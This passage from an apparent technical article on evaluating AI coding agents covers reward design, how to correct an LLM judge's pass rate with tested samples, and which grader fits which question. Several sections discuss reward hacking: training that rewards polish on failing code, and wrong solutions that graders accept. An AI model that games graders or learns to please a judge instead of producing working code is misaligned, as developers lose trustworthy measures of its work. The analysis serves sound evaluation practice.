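| Works, polished | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Fails, plain | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fails, polished | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |

When the scores are averaged, polishing a failing program raises its reward by 0.25. On a task the model never solves, training can reinforce only polish. Multiplying the scores removes this incentive, as FrontierCode's blockers do, and lets quality count only among programs that pass. But when every attempt fails, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, which is one reason to want a judge's finer scale. Multiplication also does nothing about wrong programs that the tests accept.

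For SWE-2, Cognition used a reward of the form R = S − λC, where S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the attempt's cost, and λ sets the weight of cost at each effort level. A reward like this makes the accuracy of the grader that determines S especially important. Suppose a careful, correct solution has a penalty λC of 0.3, and a quick, wrong one that the grader accepts has a penalty of 0.1. Their rewards are 0.7 and 0.9, so training favours the wrong solution. Cognition used earlier versions of SWE-2 to help make its graders harder to exploit as training went on.

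SWE-2's gain over Kimi K3 comes from the whole training process, so it does not show what any one grader contributed. A more direct check is to run hidden tests that are not used in the reward on samples of the model's work throughout training. If the judge's scores rise while the hidden test results stay flat, either the code is improving in ways the tests don't measure or the model is learning to match the judge's preferences. Maintainers' reviews of the same samples can help determine which is happening.

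### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Tests can also correct a judge's results afterward, which is useful when a judge can grade thousands of programs but only some have good tests. Let p be the share of a system's programs that are correct, and q the share that the judge accepts. Let a be the judge's acceptance rate on correct programs, and f its rate on wrong ones.

The programs that the judge accepts consist of correct ones, which make up p·a of the total, and wrong ones, which make up (1 − p)·f. Adding them gives:

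q = p·a + (1 − p)·f

Rearranging gives q − f = p(a − f), and therefore:

p = (q − f) / (a − f)

To use the formula, a developer runs tests on a random sample of the programs and treats the results as the truth. The developer then estimates a as the share of passing programs in the sample that the judge accepts, and f as the share of failing ones it accepts.

Suppose System X really solves 60% of its tasks and System Y solves 66%. The judge accepts 95% of correct programs from both, but it likes the style of System X and accepts 30% of its wrong programs, compared with 10% of System Y's:

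| System | True rate p | a | f | Judge's pass rate q | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.69 | (0.69 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.60 |
| Y | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.10 ≈ 0.66 | (0.661 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.66 |

The judge ranks System X first, and the correction restores the true order, but only because it uses a separate value of f for each system. A single correction for all systems cannot remove a bias that favours one of them. For example, pooling the wrong programs of both systems would give an f of about 0.21 and corrected rates of 0.65 for System X and 0.61 for System Y, which is still the wrong order.

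The correction needs a fairly large tested sample. Suppose the judge grades a very large number of programs from each system and the developer tests 200 from each. The estimated gap between the systems then has a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points, while the real gap is only 6. Using the test results alone would give a standard error of 4.8 points, so the judge adds little precision.

When the sample comes from the same batch as the other programs, a simpler correction works better. In System X's sample, the expected test pass rate is 60% and the judge's is 69%, so the developer subtracts 9 points from the judge's pass rate for the whole batch. This reduces the standard error of the gap to 3.2 points. The formula with a and f is more useful for a later batch in which the share of working programs has changed but the judge's two acceptance rates have not. If those rates also change,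 for instance because the tasks get harder or the system's style shifts, the developer has to test a new sample.

A weak judge makes the formula less precise, because dividing by a − f magnifies any error in q. For the Django patches in Shen and colleagues' study, a − f was about 0.49 for Opus 5.5 at high effort and 0.16 for Haiku 5.5 at low effort. A one-point error in q would become two points with Opus and about six with Haiku. When a equals f, the judge's verdict gives no information about correctness and the formula has no solution. If a judge has several biases, the regression models in *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* can estimate them together with the systems' abilities.

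The correction also depends on the tests being accurate. If test results define which programs count as correct, the formula estimates the share that would pass the tests, which may not be the share that works. Suppose the tests are too strict and reject 10% of System Y's correct programs, but make no other mistakes. System Y's corrected rate is then 0.66 × 0.90 = 0.594, which puts it behind System X again. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

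Shen and colleagues found such errors when they rechecked the labels of all 90 patches in their study. They changed eight labels from wrong to correct, seven of them because a test enforced a detail that the issue did not specify. They changed three others from correct to wrong because they found inputs that the official fixes handled and the patches did not. If they had rechecked only the labels that differed from the reviewers' verdicts, every change would have made the reviewers look more accurate.

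### Which grader for which question

The best grader depends on what someone needs to know:

| Question | Grader | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program return the right results? | Hidden tests | Untested cases and unstated requirements |
| Does the patch break existing features? | The project's existing tests | Features without tests |
| Would the agent's own tests catch the bug? | Those tests, run on the old and new code | Tests that share the code's mistake |
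| Does the patch follow a written convention? | A linter or a small checking program, then a judge for what they cannot check | Rules that conflict with the existing code |
| Is the code readable and well designed? | A judge that agrees with the project's maintainers, or a maintainer | Preferences that the maintainers do not share |
| Which of one model's patches is best? | Tests, with a judge to exclude weak patches and break ties | Toxic tests and confident claims by the agent |
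| Which of two systems solves more tasks? | Hidden tests, or a judge corrected separately for each system | Style offsets and errors in the tests |
| What should training reward? | Tests first, then a judge for quality among programs that pass | Rising judge scores without better test results |

Whether a patch is ready to merge depends on the answers to several of these questions. A project can block patches that are incorrect or break its firmest rules, use a judge to point out weaknesses in the rest, and leave the decision to a maintainer.
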